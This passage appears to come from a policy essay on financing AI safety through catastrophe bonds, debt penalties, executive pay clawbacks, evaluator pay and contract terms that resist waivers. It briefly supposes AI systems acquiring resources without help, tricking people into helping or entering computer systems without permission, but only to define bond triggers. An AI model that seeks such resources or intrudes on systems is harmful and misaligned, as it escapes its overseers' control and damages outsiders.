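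Their model predicts the return that investors will demand. Let Z be the AI system's effect on the world, with negative values for harm. Investors believe that Z has an average of μ and a spread of s, and they lose everything if Z falls to the trigger τ or below. The model assumes a bell-shaped distribution called the logistic, which makes the chance of a loss

p = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s)).

Investors could instead earn a safe return r. They dislike risk, and a measures how much. In a competitive market, the bond's return R adjusts until both investments are equally attractive:

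1 − e^(−ar) = (1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR)).

The left side is an investor's satisfaction from the safe return, r. The right side is the satisfaction from R, multiplied by the chance of receiving R. Both r and R include the principal, so a return of 1.04 means a yield of 4%.

In the model, R falls as μ rises, so investors accept a lower yield on a system they expect to do more good. R rises with s if and only if τ < μ. Investors therefore demand a higher yield on a system they understand poorly, as long as they expect it to do better than the trigger. If they expected it to do worse, more uncertainty would lower the yield they demand. The following figures are illustrative, with r = 1.04 and a = 1.

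| Case | μ | s | τ | Chance of losing everything | Yield demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 1 | −4 | 1.8% | 7.4% |
| Safer system | 1 | 1 | −4 | 0.7% | 5.2% |
| Poorly understood system | 0 | 2 | −4 | 11.9% | 32.4% |
| Narrower trigger | 0 | 1 | −6 | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The last row shows a problem. Papyshev and colleagues expect investors to demand a higher yield if a company chooses a trigger that is too narrow. Their model implies a lower yield, because investors lose their money when the trigger is met, and a narrow trigger is less likely to be met. A company could borrow cheaply by defining an event that would almost never happen, and investors would gladly accept 4.5%. This would hurt the potential victims, who have no part in the sale.

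Investors may well charge extra for a bond with a vague trigger if they can't tell when they would lose money. But if an auditor reported that a trigger was uselessly narrow, a bondholder should be pleased, because a loss would be less likely. A regulator, or a customer who insists on the cover, would therefore have to set a minimum breadth for the trigger.

Investors also have to estimate μ and s. Papyshev and colleagues accept that neither outsiders nor auditors can estimate the true risks in advance. The auditor would instead certify that the company manages risk well, and investors would compare ratings and yields, as they do with ordinary bonds. But AI ratings would start with almost no track record, whereas ordinary credit ratings draw on a long record of defaults. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* reports that neither buyers nor sellers of insurance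 know how to price AI threats. Insurers haven't agreed on what AI is, either. According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, some policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, while others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. If specialists haven't settled these questions, a pension fund probably won't notice a defective trigger.

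The second result, in which disclosure lowers the yield, assumes that disclosure reduces s and leaves μ unchanged. If a company at the starting point knows that its system is worse than investors think, disclosing this might reduce μ to −1 and s only to 0.9, which would raise the yield from 7.4% to 10.7%. Companies with bad news would still have a reason to withhold it, so the auditor needs a right of access.

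The model also sets the yield when the company sells the bond. After that, investors will pay for some of the damage the company might otherwise have paid for, so the owners could become slightly less careful until they need to sell another bond.

### A catastrophe bond with a safety index

A price that changes during the life of the bond would reduce this problem. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, January 2026) suggests one. It proposes adapting the catastrophe bonds that insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes to cover disasters such as an AI-run cyberattack that badly damages a power grid.

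Singh reports in *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds to cover AI data centre risks* that insurers were considering ordinary catastrophe bonds of up to $1 billion for a data center or group of data centers, mainly against natural disasters. Reti and Weil's bond would pay out because of what an AI system did, rather than because an event such as an earthquake destroyed the computers.

The AI company would set up a separate legal entity to hold investors' money in safe assets, and would pay the investors every year. If the defined catastrophe occurred, the entity would release some or all of the money. The annual payment would be a base rate plus a surcharge that depended on a Catastrophic Risk Index, which doesn't exist yet. Reti and Weil hope that an industry group or standards body could build the index from the work of evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research.

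Reti and Weil estimate that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year. Buyers of catastrophe bonds want much more than their expected loss, especially for a new kind of risk, so Reti and Weil add four to six times that amount (8% to 12%). This brings the annual payment to between 10% and 14% of the money invested. They assume that five companies could each pay about $10 million a year. The resulting $50 million would support $500 million of cover at 10% or roughly $350 million at 14%. With government mandates and more participants, they think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

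These are small sums for the companies involved. At its third-quarter pace in 2026, Anthropic took in $10 million about every 80 minutes. The $500 million of cover would be larger than any described in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, which reports that the reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million against errors by AI models. But insurers quoted in the article put the largest AI companies' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. In the earlier hypothetical release decision, $500 million would pay for 0.25% of the $200 billion of damage to outsiders. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* notes that Anthropic's prospectus warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

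Even a small bond might produce a useful price. Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible yield, that would suggest the risk was higher than companies or regulators had assumed. It could also mean that investors disliked the terms. They would probably lose their money at a bad time, because an AI disaster would also lower the price of technology shares. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could offset this by also betting against those shares.

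The index would have little effect at the proposed scale. If each of the five companies had $100 million of cover, an increase in the annual payment from 10% to 14% of that cover would cost a company $4 million a year. But a much larger bond could matter, because the markup magnifies differences in risk. In the hypothetical case, an early release raises the chance of an incident from 1% to 5%. If investors charged five to seven times the expected loss, as Reti and Weil assume, the annual payment would rise by 20 to 28 percentage points. The bond would also pay for some of the owners' losses from the extra incidents, which is worth 4 points to them. The remaining 16 to 24 points would cancel the owners' $2.2 billion gain in one year if the company had between $9 billion and $14 billion of cover.

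That is two or three times the cover Reti and Weil foresee for the entire industry, but it isn't absurd for a company worth $100 billion. The harder requirement is an index that can distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk before anything goes wrong, and nobody has shown that they can build one.

The bond also needs a trigger, and Reti and Weil discuss three kinds. A court's award of damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to more than a certain amount of resources without help, would allow fast payment but might not be a catastrophe. A threshold for total AI losses across the industry would avoid arguments about which company was at fault, but careful companies would share the cost of losses caused by careless ones.

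One reader of AI Frontiers called this "a little hand wavy" and asked whether an AI controls a fund if the account is in the name of a person who obeys it. The reader also asked what happens if the AI tricks a human into helping, if a human helps willingly, or if AIs from several companies cooperate. Another reader objected that after the worst catastrophes there would be no courts or industry left.

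Reti and Weil's article proposes that a specified technical failure would move the money into escrow, and victims would receive it once a court confirmed liability. They expect the first bonds to try several versions and investors to choose among them. Their proposal would protect investors from false alarms and set the money aside early, but victims would still have to wait for the court. Whoever drafts the bond would also still have to answer the reader's questions. Martin Eling, an insurance economist, has a similar concern. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, he considers losses with unclear responsibility, and failures that hit many organizations at once, much harder to insure than ordinary errors.

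A first bond could avoid some of these problems by covering less. For example, it might pay out only if an arbitrator found that one company's model had entered computer systems without permission and caused more than $1 billion of damage within 30 days. The second reader is right that compensation is irrelevant after a disaster that destroys the courts. A bond could help prevent such a disaster only through the price the company pays beforehand.

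### Enel's missed target

Nobody appears to have sold either kind of AI bond as of early December 2026. Issuers and investors have much more experience with sustainability-linked bonds. ABN AMRO counted €257 billion of them from 400 issuers since 2019, when the Italian utility Enel sold the first.

Enel promised that by the end of 2023 its power plants would emit no more than 148 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. They had emitted 229 grams in 2022. Enel missed the target and blamed the European energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In April 2024 it announced that the interest rate on bonds tied to the target would rise by 0.25 percentage points. Bloomberg's *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds* estimated the extra interest at roughly €83 million and called it the most significant penalty the market had seen.

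Enel's penalty for missing its bond target was very small. Leung (2024), in *Takeaways from Enel's sustainability-linked bonds performance targets*, estimated the cost at about €25 million a year, or 1% of the company's interest expense. A bank credit line had the same target, but BNN Bloomberg (2024) calculated that its penalty could not exceed $6.75 million a year. An earlier miss by Greece's Public Power Corporation raised the coupon on €775 million of notes by half a percentage point, which cost the company about €4 million a year (S&P Global, 2023).

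The pensions magazine IPE reported that after Enel confirmed it had missed its target, the affected bonds beat the company's other bonds by an average of 0.59%. The bondholders' gain probably did no harm, because they don't run Enel's power plants. But a lender to an AI company might also supply its computing and have some say over a launch. In that case, the extra interest should go to an outside foundation, like the forfeited shares.

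Enel's emissions fell a lot. Its *Statement on KPI#1* gives a figure of 97 grams for 2025, compared with the target of 130 in its bonds. A penalty of 1% of interest expense is unlikely to have caused this. Leung attributes some of the recent changes to how much hydropower and coal Enel used. Enel had also sold its Russian plants in 2022, which lowered its average without shutting them down. Removing those plants cut the 2017 baseline from 416 grams to 365, but the 148-gram target stayed the same. An AI company could similarly improve its measured safety by selling a dangerous model or moving it to an affiliate, so the contract should keep applying to the model after a transfer.

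Enel's bonds handle measurement much better. The company specifies which gases and which kinds of combustion count, and it can't use carbon credits to improve the figure. In one of its bonds, the higher rate starts with the first interest period after an outside verifier publishes its report. A safety bond could copy that timing, but it would need an auditor's judgment instead of an emissions figure in grams.

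### Weak targets and a shrinking market

Borrowers have several ways to make a step-up nearly harmless. They can set a target that is easy to meet. Leung criticized Enel's 2026 target, which was only 3.8% stricter than its 2025 target. Borrowers can also choose a late test date. If a five-year bond's target is tested at the end of year four, the higher coupon applies for only one year. Or the bond can include a call option, which allows early repayment, so a company that expects to miss its target could pay off the bond before the penalty adds up.

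*Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Ul Haq and Doumbia, 2022) found that bonds with step-ups were more likely to have both features. Larger penalties tended to come with later test dates, so some bonds were less strict than they appeared. Companies with high emissions were also more likely to use the loopholes. BloombergNEF found that the largest bonds, which make up half the market, had an average step-up of only 0.25 percentage points. Some borrowers had also capped the penalty or didn't have to pay it until years after the test.

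Researchers disagree about whether borrowers pay lower interest in return. Kölbel and Lambillon (2023), in *Who Pays for Sustainability*, found that they do, and that the average saving exceeds the maximum penalty. In an earlier draft (2022), they estimated that the average bond saved its issuer $7.1 million and exposed it to a penalty of $4.1 million. A company could therefore miss every target and still be $3 million ahead. The size of the penalty was not clearly related to the yield, and a company's first such bond earned the largest discount, so investors seem to have accepted lower yields for the bond's symbolic value.

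Lefournier (2023) argues instead that investors price these bonds at the same yield as the company's ordinary ones. He also thinks that no choice of step-up or test date would lower the borrower's costs much, and that a large step-up suits neither side. If he is right, the borrower takes on a penalty and gets nothing for it, whereas Kölbel and Lambillon's result would mean that the borrower profits whether or not it keeps its promise. Neither result suggests that the penalty changed what companies did.

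The market has shrunk since 2021. ESG Today's *Transition Bond Issuance to Double in 2026* reports that Moody's recorded a peak of $96 billion that year and forecast about $25 billion for 2026. That forecast now looks optimistic. According to ESG Today's *Green Bond Issuance Hits New Record in Q2 2026*, borrowers sold only about $3 billion in each of the four quarters to mid-2026, and first-half volume was 63% lower than a year earlier. Loans with sustainability targets have declined too. ING's *Global sustainable finance 2026* (2026) reports that the combined volume of these bonds and loans fell by 54% in the first half of the year, to just over $60 billion, though that figure may omit some private loans.

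In September 2025, Enel sold $4.5 billion of ordinary bonds and said it "no longer needs" financing with specific sustainability targets, according to PV Tech's *Enel issues US$4.5 billion bond, says it ‘no longer needs’ sustainability financing* (2025).

The bonds that remain may be better. Climate Bonds Initiative's *Sustainable Debt Global State of the Market 2025* found that 40% of the volume sold in 2025 met the organization's standard, the highest share it had recorded. Moody's thinks volume is low partly because investors are scrutinizing weak targets. Meanwhile, sales of green bonds, which raise money for environmental projects, reached a record $193 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Investors evidently still like environmental bonds, but both they and borrowers have become less interested in bonds with a penalty.

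### A $2 billion note

Suppose the hypothetical $100 billion company borrows $2 billion for five years, and the interest rate rises by half a percentage point if it releases its model without the auditor's certificate. The penalty is $10 million a year, or $50 million in total. The owners gain $2.2 billion on average from the early release, so the penalty would do little to deter them.

To match that gain, the annual interest rate would have to rise by 22 percentage points, from a normal 7% to 29%, adding $440 million a year for five years. Even this increase would be too small if the owners value later payments less than immediate ones, or if they hope that a careless release will pass the audit. With the pass rates used earlier, the extra interest would have to total about $3.67 billion, or nearly 37 points a year. No finance director would agree to such terms while ordinary loans were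 available.

The step-up becomes more reasonable if it applies to more debt.

| Debt with the safety condition | Annual step-up that costs $2.2 billion over five years |
|---|---|
| $2 billion | 22 points |
| $10 billion | 4.4 points |
| $22 billion | 2 points |
| $88 billion | 0.5 points |

A company that borrows every year could reach the middle of this table. If lenders treated an uncertified release as bad news about the borrower, they would also charge more for each new loan, with or without a clause. AI companies with huge computing bills may need to borrow on this scale. But Enel's experience isn't encouraging. Less than 18 months after it announced the step-up, investors placed about $14.4 billion of orders for $4.5 billion of its ordinary bonds. They may have noticed that its emissions had fallen, but they clearly didn't hold the missed target against it for long.

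A default clause could be a stronger deterrent than any plausible coupon. It lists events that let lenders demand immediate repayment, and an uncertified release could be one of them. Since repaying a $2 billion loan cancels the debt, the only cost to the company would be the expense of replacing it quickly, which a $100 billion company could probably manage. If its other loans had cross-default clauses, those lenders could demand repayment too, and the risk of $30 billion falling due in the same week would make an uncertified release far less tempting.

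A default could leave the company without the money to repair an unsafe model, as a withheld tranche could. Leung suggests that a borrower that misses a target could be required to take remedial action as well as pay a higher coupon. An AI loan could first require the company to return the model to its previous release stage and pay for repairs. The release would count as a default only if the company refused.

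Debt terms also matter more when one lender supplies much of a company's money. A small AI developer might depend on a $2 billion credit line for most of next year's computing. If the lender could withhold the next tranche until the auditor certified the model, the developer would have to take the audit seriously. A publicly traded company could probably sell new shares instead.

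## Pay for executives, staff and evaluators

Investors and lenders can press for an early or late release, but executives and staff make the decision and often own a large part of the company. Financial Express reports that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders kept roughly 240 million shares after the public sale. Together they hold about 22% of the Class A stock. At the sale price of $83 a share, chief executive Dario Amodei's stake was worth $19.7 billion.

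His pay for 2025 was $18 million, and a 1% rise in the share price earns him about 11 times that. If an early release raised Anthropic's value by 2.2%, as in the hypothetical company, he would gain around $430 million. With the audit pass rates used earlier, he would prefer a careful release only if at least $720 million, or 40 times his 2025 pay, depended on passing the audit. No ordinary bonus is that large, so the condition would have to apply to about 3.7% of the shares he already owns.

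Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, although The Free Press Journal's *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth* notes that the pledges aren't legally binding. Founders who forfeited shares they had meant to donate anyway would lose little personally, so the forfeiture should come out of the 20% they plan to keep.

### Milestones in executive pay today

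AI companies already attach conditions to their executives' shares. In June 2025 Amodei received 1.7 million restricted stock units, which are promises of shares. According to Financial Express, they vest quarterly from February 2026, provided Anthropic has gone public. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* reports that the executives' 2026 awards also depend on their staying at the company and on its going public. Neither account of the prospectus mentions a safety condition.

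SpaceX, which now includes xAI, has promised Elon Musk extra shares if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on Mars, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*. If a board can tie pay to a goal this unusual, it can also tie pay to a safety audit.

### What each kind of term does to the decision

Consider again the chief executive who owns 1% of the hypothetical $100 billion company and gains $22 million on average from an early release.

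Delayed vesting gives executives a reason to stay, but they receive the same number of shares whether or not an auditor has approved the model. It can make them care too much about the share price on vesting dates. Alex Edmans and colleagues found in 2018 that chief executives released more discretionary news in months when their shares vested. Companies had chosen those months years earlier, so the news can't have determined the dates. A new model is about the biggest news an AI company can release. Small, frequent installments like Anthropic's should weaken the temptation to time releases around vesting, because no single date matters much.

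Vesting also affects executives who object to a launch, because they could lose their unvested shares if the board fires them. In October 2026 Anthropic signed severance agreements that speed up vesting after certain dismissals. These agreements protect executives who object, but also let them collect their shares before anyone knows how the last model turned out. A safety contract could instead keep the original vesting schedule running after a dismissal, so that the executive neither loses the shares nor gets them early.

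**A holding period** has the same weakness as the limits on selling described earlier. If the chief executive could sell right after an early launch to buyers who hadn't noticed the extra risk, she would gain 1% of $3 billion, or $30 million. Having to hold the shares lowers that gain only to $22 million.

Anthropic restricts its staff differently, by limiting how they sell their shares. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, staff can sell 35% of their shares after the first quarterly results, but after that most must fix the number, price and date of each sale in advance, and many must then wait 60 days. An employee bound by both rules who discovers a dangerous flaw can't rush to sell before the news gets out. But a serious flaw may take much longer than 60 days to cause harm.

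**A safety scorecard** makes part of a bonus depend on meeting safety goals. If the chief executive's annual bonus is $5 million and safety counts for a fifth of it, the executive can lose at most $1 million by missing those goals, which is less than the $22 million gain from hurrying.

**A clawback** can involve much more money, but the repayment needed to deter an executive from hurrying depends on the trigger. If the executive repays only after an accident, and hurrying raises the chance of one by 4 percentage points, the repayment must be at least $550 million. If the trigger is releasing a model without the auditor's certificate, anything over $22 million is enough, because everyone will know about the release.

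American stock exchanges require listed companies to recover executives' pay when it was based on misstated accounts. That rule doesn't cover safety failures, and it generally doesn't cover shares that vest only with time. Companies can go further. After the scandal over unauthorized accounts, Wells Fargo took back or canceled about $69 million of its former chief executive's pay. Canceling unvested shares is much easier than recovering money an executive has spent, so a drafter should keep enough shares unvested to cover the penalty.

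### Bankers' bonuses

Regulators turned to bankers' pay after the 2008 financial crisis, on the theory that large immediate bonuses had encouraged reckless lending. The evidence for that theory is mixed. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz (2011) compared nearly 100 American banks and found no sign that banks did better in the crisis when their chief executives' financial interests were more closely aligned with those of shareholders. If anything, those banks did worse. The chief executives mostly kept their shares and lost a great deal of money.

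Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann (2010) found that the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. They kept that money when the banks collapsed. The two studies are compatible, because executives can lose a fortune in a disaster and still come out far ahead. Even those who lose heavily may simply have misjudged the risk. Holding shares also wouldn't make a banker care about losses that fell on taxpayers.

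In response, European rules delayed part of bankers' bonuses for several years and let banks cancel it if losses emerged. Britain made its most senior bankers wait up to seven years, then shortened the minimum to four in 2025. The effect of the delays is hard to measure because regulators were also making banks hold more capital and supervising them more closely.

A laboratory experiment published by the Bank of England in 2018 avoids that problem. Participants chose among investments under different bonus schemes. Those whose bonus rose with their returns took more risk than those on fixed pay, but they took less risk when they could lose the bonus after a bad result. This effect weakened when participants had to reach a performance target to earn any bonus. A safety clawback may likewise do less to restrain AI executives who also have a growth target like Meta's. Students or volunteers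 playing for small sums are only rough stand-ins for executives with billions.

Longer delays aren't always better, either. Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp (2022) modeled how a bank's shareholders would respond to a compulsory delay in managers' pay. Managers value late money less, so rewarding care becomes more expensive and shareholders may settle for less of it. A moderate delay can increase care under some conditions, but in their model a very long one reduces it. A drafter should therefore fix both the delay and the amount at stake, because a board could otherwise comply with the delay but shrink the amount.

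### Environmental and social scorecards

Scorecards are far more common than safety clawbacks. Shira Cohen and colleagues (2023) studied more than 4,000 listed companies in 21 countries and found that the share that tied executive pay to environmental, social or governance goals rose from 1% in 2011 to 38% in 2021. Companies that adopted these goals tended to improve on measures such as carbon emissions. But companies choose whether to adopt them, and some had probably decided to cut emissions before they added the bonus.

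Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita (2022) are much more skeptical. They read the pay disclosures of America's 100 largest listed companies for 2020 and found that just over half used such goals. In almost every case, an outsider could not tell whether the goals were demanding or merely a way to pay the chief executive more. The goals also covered only a few of the things that matter to workers, customers or the public, so paying executives to meet them could draw effort away from the rest, as in the multitask theory described earlier.

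Later research by Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett supports the first complaint. Large American companies almost never reported missing all their environmental and social targets, while roughly a fifth missed all their financial ones. This is more likely because boards set easy social targets than because executives are unusually good at meeting them. Southern California Edison's bonuses, which rose in a year when safety worsened, fit the same pattern.

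### Microsoft and Boeing

Microsoft tied its senior executives' pay to security in May 2024, after a US government review found that the company could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into officials' email. From that July, cybersecurity work determined a third of the individual-performance portion of each executive's bonus. The company also made security part of every employee's performance review.

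The amounts were small for top executives. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for that fiscal year, and it paid him $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose by 63% to $79.1 million, mostly because of his shares. Microsoft's engineers may well have given security more attention, since performance reviews matter more to people who get most of their income from salary. But there is no comparison group to show whether the pay changes had an effect, and Microsoft had other reasons to improve after its embarrassment before Congress.

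Boeing's experience is more discouraging. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing later added safety and quality to the operational goals that determined a quarter of executives' annual bonus scores. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. Boeing then raised the weight of safety and quality to 60% of the bonus score in its commercial aircraft division.

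The earlier scorecard did not prevent the blowout, though nobody can say whether a 60% weight would have. The new plan is just as hard to judge, because the Federal Aviation Administration also capped 737 production and increased its inspections. The production cap may matter more than the bonus because it removes the reward for speed, which a safety bonus has to compete with.

### The vote at Meta

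Shareholders tried to start something similar at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and develops AI models. Their proposal asked only for a report on whether the company could tie senior executives' pay to improvements in child safety. Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026) argued for the proposal, noting that two juries had just found against Meta, more than 2,400 lawsuits were pending, and its insurers had refused to cover them. Yet Meta's pay plan had no measurable, weighted condition for child safety.

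The board replied in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) that the existing plan was adequate. A committee of independent directors sets bonuses after considering four company priorities, one of which is "making progress on societal issues related to our business." The board did not state a weight for that priority or a test for meeting it, which is the kind of opacity that Bebchuk and Tallarita criticize.

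Shareholders rejected the proposal on May 27, 2026, with 169 million votes for and 4.78 billion against, according to Meta's filing. That is 3.4% support. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, controls most of the votes, but *Meta AGM Results* calculates that support would have been only 11.1% without his shares. An earlier child safety proposal won 59% of the votes outside management's control in 2024. Support for social proposals has fallen generally since then, but investors may also dislike interfering with pay.

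PR Newswire (2026) carried the proponents' suggestion that Meta measure harassment reports, time spent on its apps and removals of underage accounts. There is some reason to doubt these measures. Executives could reduce harassment reports by making them harder to file, and European regulators had already found that reporting could take up to seven clicks. Removals might rise because Meta was looking harder or because more children were joining. An AI company that paid bonuses for having few incidents would have the same problem.

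The plan would also not have affected Zuckerberg, the person with the most power, because he takes a salary of $1, with no bonus and no new share awards. The proponents noted that Meta had given other executives a bonus plan worth hundreds of millions of dollars each, which pays in full only if the company's market value reaches $9 trillion by 2031. A child safety score in the annual bonus would have affected a tiny amount of pay by comparison.

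In August, Meta agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay more than $17 billion to settle claims by families and 29 states, according to As You Sow's *Shareholders Warned Meta’s Board About Child Safety Seven Years Ago* (2026). As You Sow, which campaigns on such issues, presents the settlement as a result of ignoring shareholders. The settlement shows the risk was real, but the features at issue were years old by then, and a report on executive pay in 2026 couldn't have undone them.

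Shareholders do not appear to have voted on any proposal to tie executive pay to frontier AI safety. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) counted at least ten AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta and described none of this kind. Average support for AI proposals at the three companies fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026. One of the closest proposals got 3.7% support. In it, SHARE (2026), a Canadian investor group, and two partners asked Alphabet to make its board's audit committee formally responsible for overseeing AI.

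Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes, so together they could defeat a safety condition on pay if it were put to a vote. Supporters of such a condition would do better to approach the board's compensation committee. Financial Express reports that the committee's chair is Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis and so is probably used to waiting for regulatory approval.

### Cash or shares for the people who judge the risk

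AI companies usually pay the staff who test their models partly in shares, like other employees. Critics call this a conflict of interest, because an evaluator whose warning delays a release may lose a lot of money. They propose paying evaluators entirely in cash.

Amodei's restricted stock units were worth $9.26 million when he received them in June 2025 and about $143 million at the price of the public sale. An evaluator who received $600,000 of the same stock on the same day would have held about $9.2 million worth at the sale price. A negative report that cut the share price by 5% would then cost that evaluator $460,000.

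People who favor shares reply that when somebody gives up $460,000 to say that a model is dangerous, colleagues have good reason to believe it. Evaluators on separate terms might also seem like outsiders or rivals, and executives could find them easier to ignore. If the main problem is that companies disregard warnings, rather than that evaluators fail to give them, paying evaluators in cash might make it worse.

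Supporters of cash answer that a company's decision shouldn't depend on how loyal its evaluators seem or how much they have sacrificed, and that a company that needs such signals has a bad process for managing risk. That is true, but many companies have bad processes. Some people who take the signaling argument seriously still favor cash on balance.

For a safety milestone, paying evaluators in cash seems clearly better than paying them in shares. According to the signaling argument, holding shares makes an evaluator's warnings more believable but their approvals less believable, and investors get paid after an approval. Shares may also discourage an evaluator who is only 60% sure of a danger from speaking up, and the company should hear such warnings. The outside auditor would still make the final decision, but would rely on these employees' tests and records.

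Anthropic uses both fixed pay and stock for the people who oversee it. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust hold no equity, according to Anthropic, and their chair receives a fixed fee. Outside directors, who approve changes to the company's safety policy, get $100,000 a year in cash and will receive $325,000 in stock from 2027.

Anthropic also tries to hire people who would accept a loss. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that the company asks candidates how they would feel if a safety decision sent its stock to zero. One candidate admitted they would not be happy. The question may put off some people who care only about money, but the right answer is easy to guess, and some candidates pay more than $4,000 for interview coaching.

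Another idea is to pay evaluators nothing until events prove them right, and then give them a large prize. This would exclude anyone without savings, and those who took the job might depend on money from someone with an interest in the result. Evaluators would also go unpaid if the company heeded their warning and fixed the flaw, because no accident would follow to prove them right.

Paying evaluators in cash instead of stock costs little if other staff still receive stock. Replacing $600,000 of stock a year would cost $30 million for 50 evaluators, compared with $600 million for 1,000 engineers. The shares that evaluators already own are a harder problem. Someone with $9 million of old stock would still lose $460,000 from a negative report, even if all their new pay were in cash. Before an employee becomes an evaluator, an independent trustee should sell those shares and put the money in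 a broad fund. The contract would also have to define who counts as an evaluator, including any manager who can overrule or rewrite a report.

Such conditions could make people reluctant to take the job or unable to leave it. A fixed term of perhaps two years, with a right to return to ordinary research afterward, would help. The company could then grant them shares again at the current price, so they wouldn't profit from any rise their own approvals had caused.

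## Keeping the terms from being waived or bypassed

People who sign a contract can usually agree to change it. In 1919 the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that they can even change a clause that forbids changes. This is a serious weakness in a safety contract, because both sides may want to drop the condition when a profitable model hasn't passed its audit.

The investor with a 10% stake in the hypothetical $100 billion company forfeits $500 million of stock if the company releases a model without the auditor's certificate, so an early release leaves this investor $280 million worse off. But if the company and the investor cancel the forfeiture before the release, the investor gains $220 million and the other owners gain $1.98 billion. Outsiders bear $8 billion of extra expected harm and have no say in the waiver.

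The contract therefore needs to give someone who doesn't profit from the release a veto over any change and the right to sue.

### Who can block a waiver

| Protection | Who can sue | What could still undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Charter term that can't change without an outsider's consent | Shareholders, and the outsider if it owns a share | A merger; a court that rejects a veto for someone who owns no shares |
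| Special share that a foundation owns | The foundation | A merger; a shareholder vote, if the charter allows one |
| Named third-party beneficiary | The beneficiary | A change the contract didn't forbid; a cheap settlement |
| Money with an escrow agent | The intended recipient, if the contract says so | A joint instruction from the company and the investor |
| Regulator's order | The regulator | A new official, or a renegotiation |
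| Public disclosure of every waiver | Securities regulators, and people who traded on misleading statements | The parties can still waive the term |

The special share is probably the strongest of these. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* normally requires approval from the board and a majority of the outstanding voting shares to change a charter. If the change would harm the special rights of one class, a majority of that class must agree too. A foundation that owns the only share in its class can therefore block any amendment that takes away its rights. The charter has to make consent to a safety waiver one of those rights. Otherwise the class vote would not stop a waiver, because canceling a forfeiture helps the investors who would have lost shares.

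Delaware courts have let companies eliminate a class's rights by merging into another company with a different charter, unless the old charter gave the class a vote on changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Drafters should include those words so that a merger can't remove the safety terms without a class vote.

By design, a supermajority of shareholders can override the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The lawyers who designed the trust explained on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the required supermajority grows over time, and that the company and large, long-standing groups of shareholders can sue to enforce the trust. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, points out that shareholders might sue trustees who hurt profits but would be unlikely to sue those who let a risky, profitable launch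 go ahead.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, worry more about guardians with too much power. Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the merger agreement set up an independent board (van den Hoek 2025, *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*). The directors chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 they announced that they wouldn't renew the license of the Israeli business that sold the ice cream. Boycotts and withdrawals by state pension funds followed. Unilever then gave the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had wanted to prevent. The directors sued, but a judge declined to block the deal and the two sides settled.

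In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried says the shareholders' "kill switch" makes Anthropic's trust workable, because trustees who can lose their power won't go too far. That seems reasonable for trustees who choose most of a company's directors. A guardian who can only refuse changes to one audit clause is much less dangerous to investors, who knew about the clause when they bought their shares. Investors therefore don't need a kill switch over the guardian, and giving them one would leave the contract worth little, since they would use it in the year when the clause was expensive.

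Naming a beneficiary is simpler than creating a share, but it gives weak protection by default. Under the usual American rule, the parties can change their promise until the beneficiary relies on it, sues to enforce it, or accepts it at their request. The contract should remove that power, and the beneficiary should sign the contract.

The foundation that receives forfeited shares should be able to sue for them, since it has a good reason to do so, but a separate guardian that can't accept money from either side should decide on waivers. If the foundation made those decisions, a company could offer it a $600 million donation to waive its claim to $500 million of shares, and the owners would still be $1.6 billion ahead.

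The parties to a standard escrow agreement can bypass its release conditions together, because it requires the agent to pay whenever both parties send a joint written instruction. The drafter has to delete that requirement. The agent should release property only on the auditor's certificate, a court order or the guardian's written consent.

A regulator is harder to buy off than a foundation. For example, California's agreement with OpenAI can't end without the state's written consent. But state attorneys general answer to voters, and a new one may have other priorities. Outsiders also usually can't force a regulator to enforce its own order.

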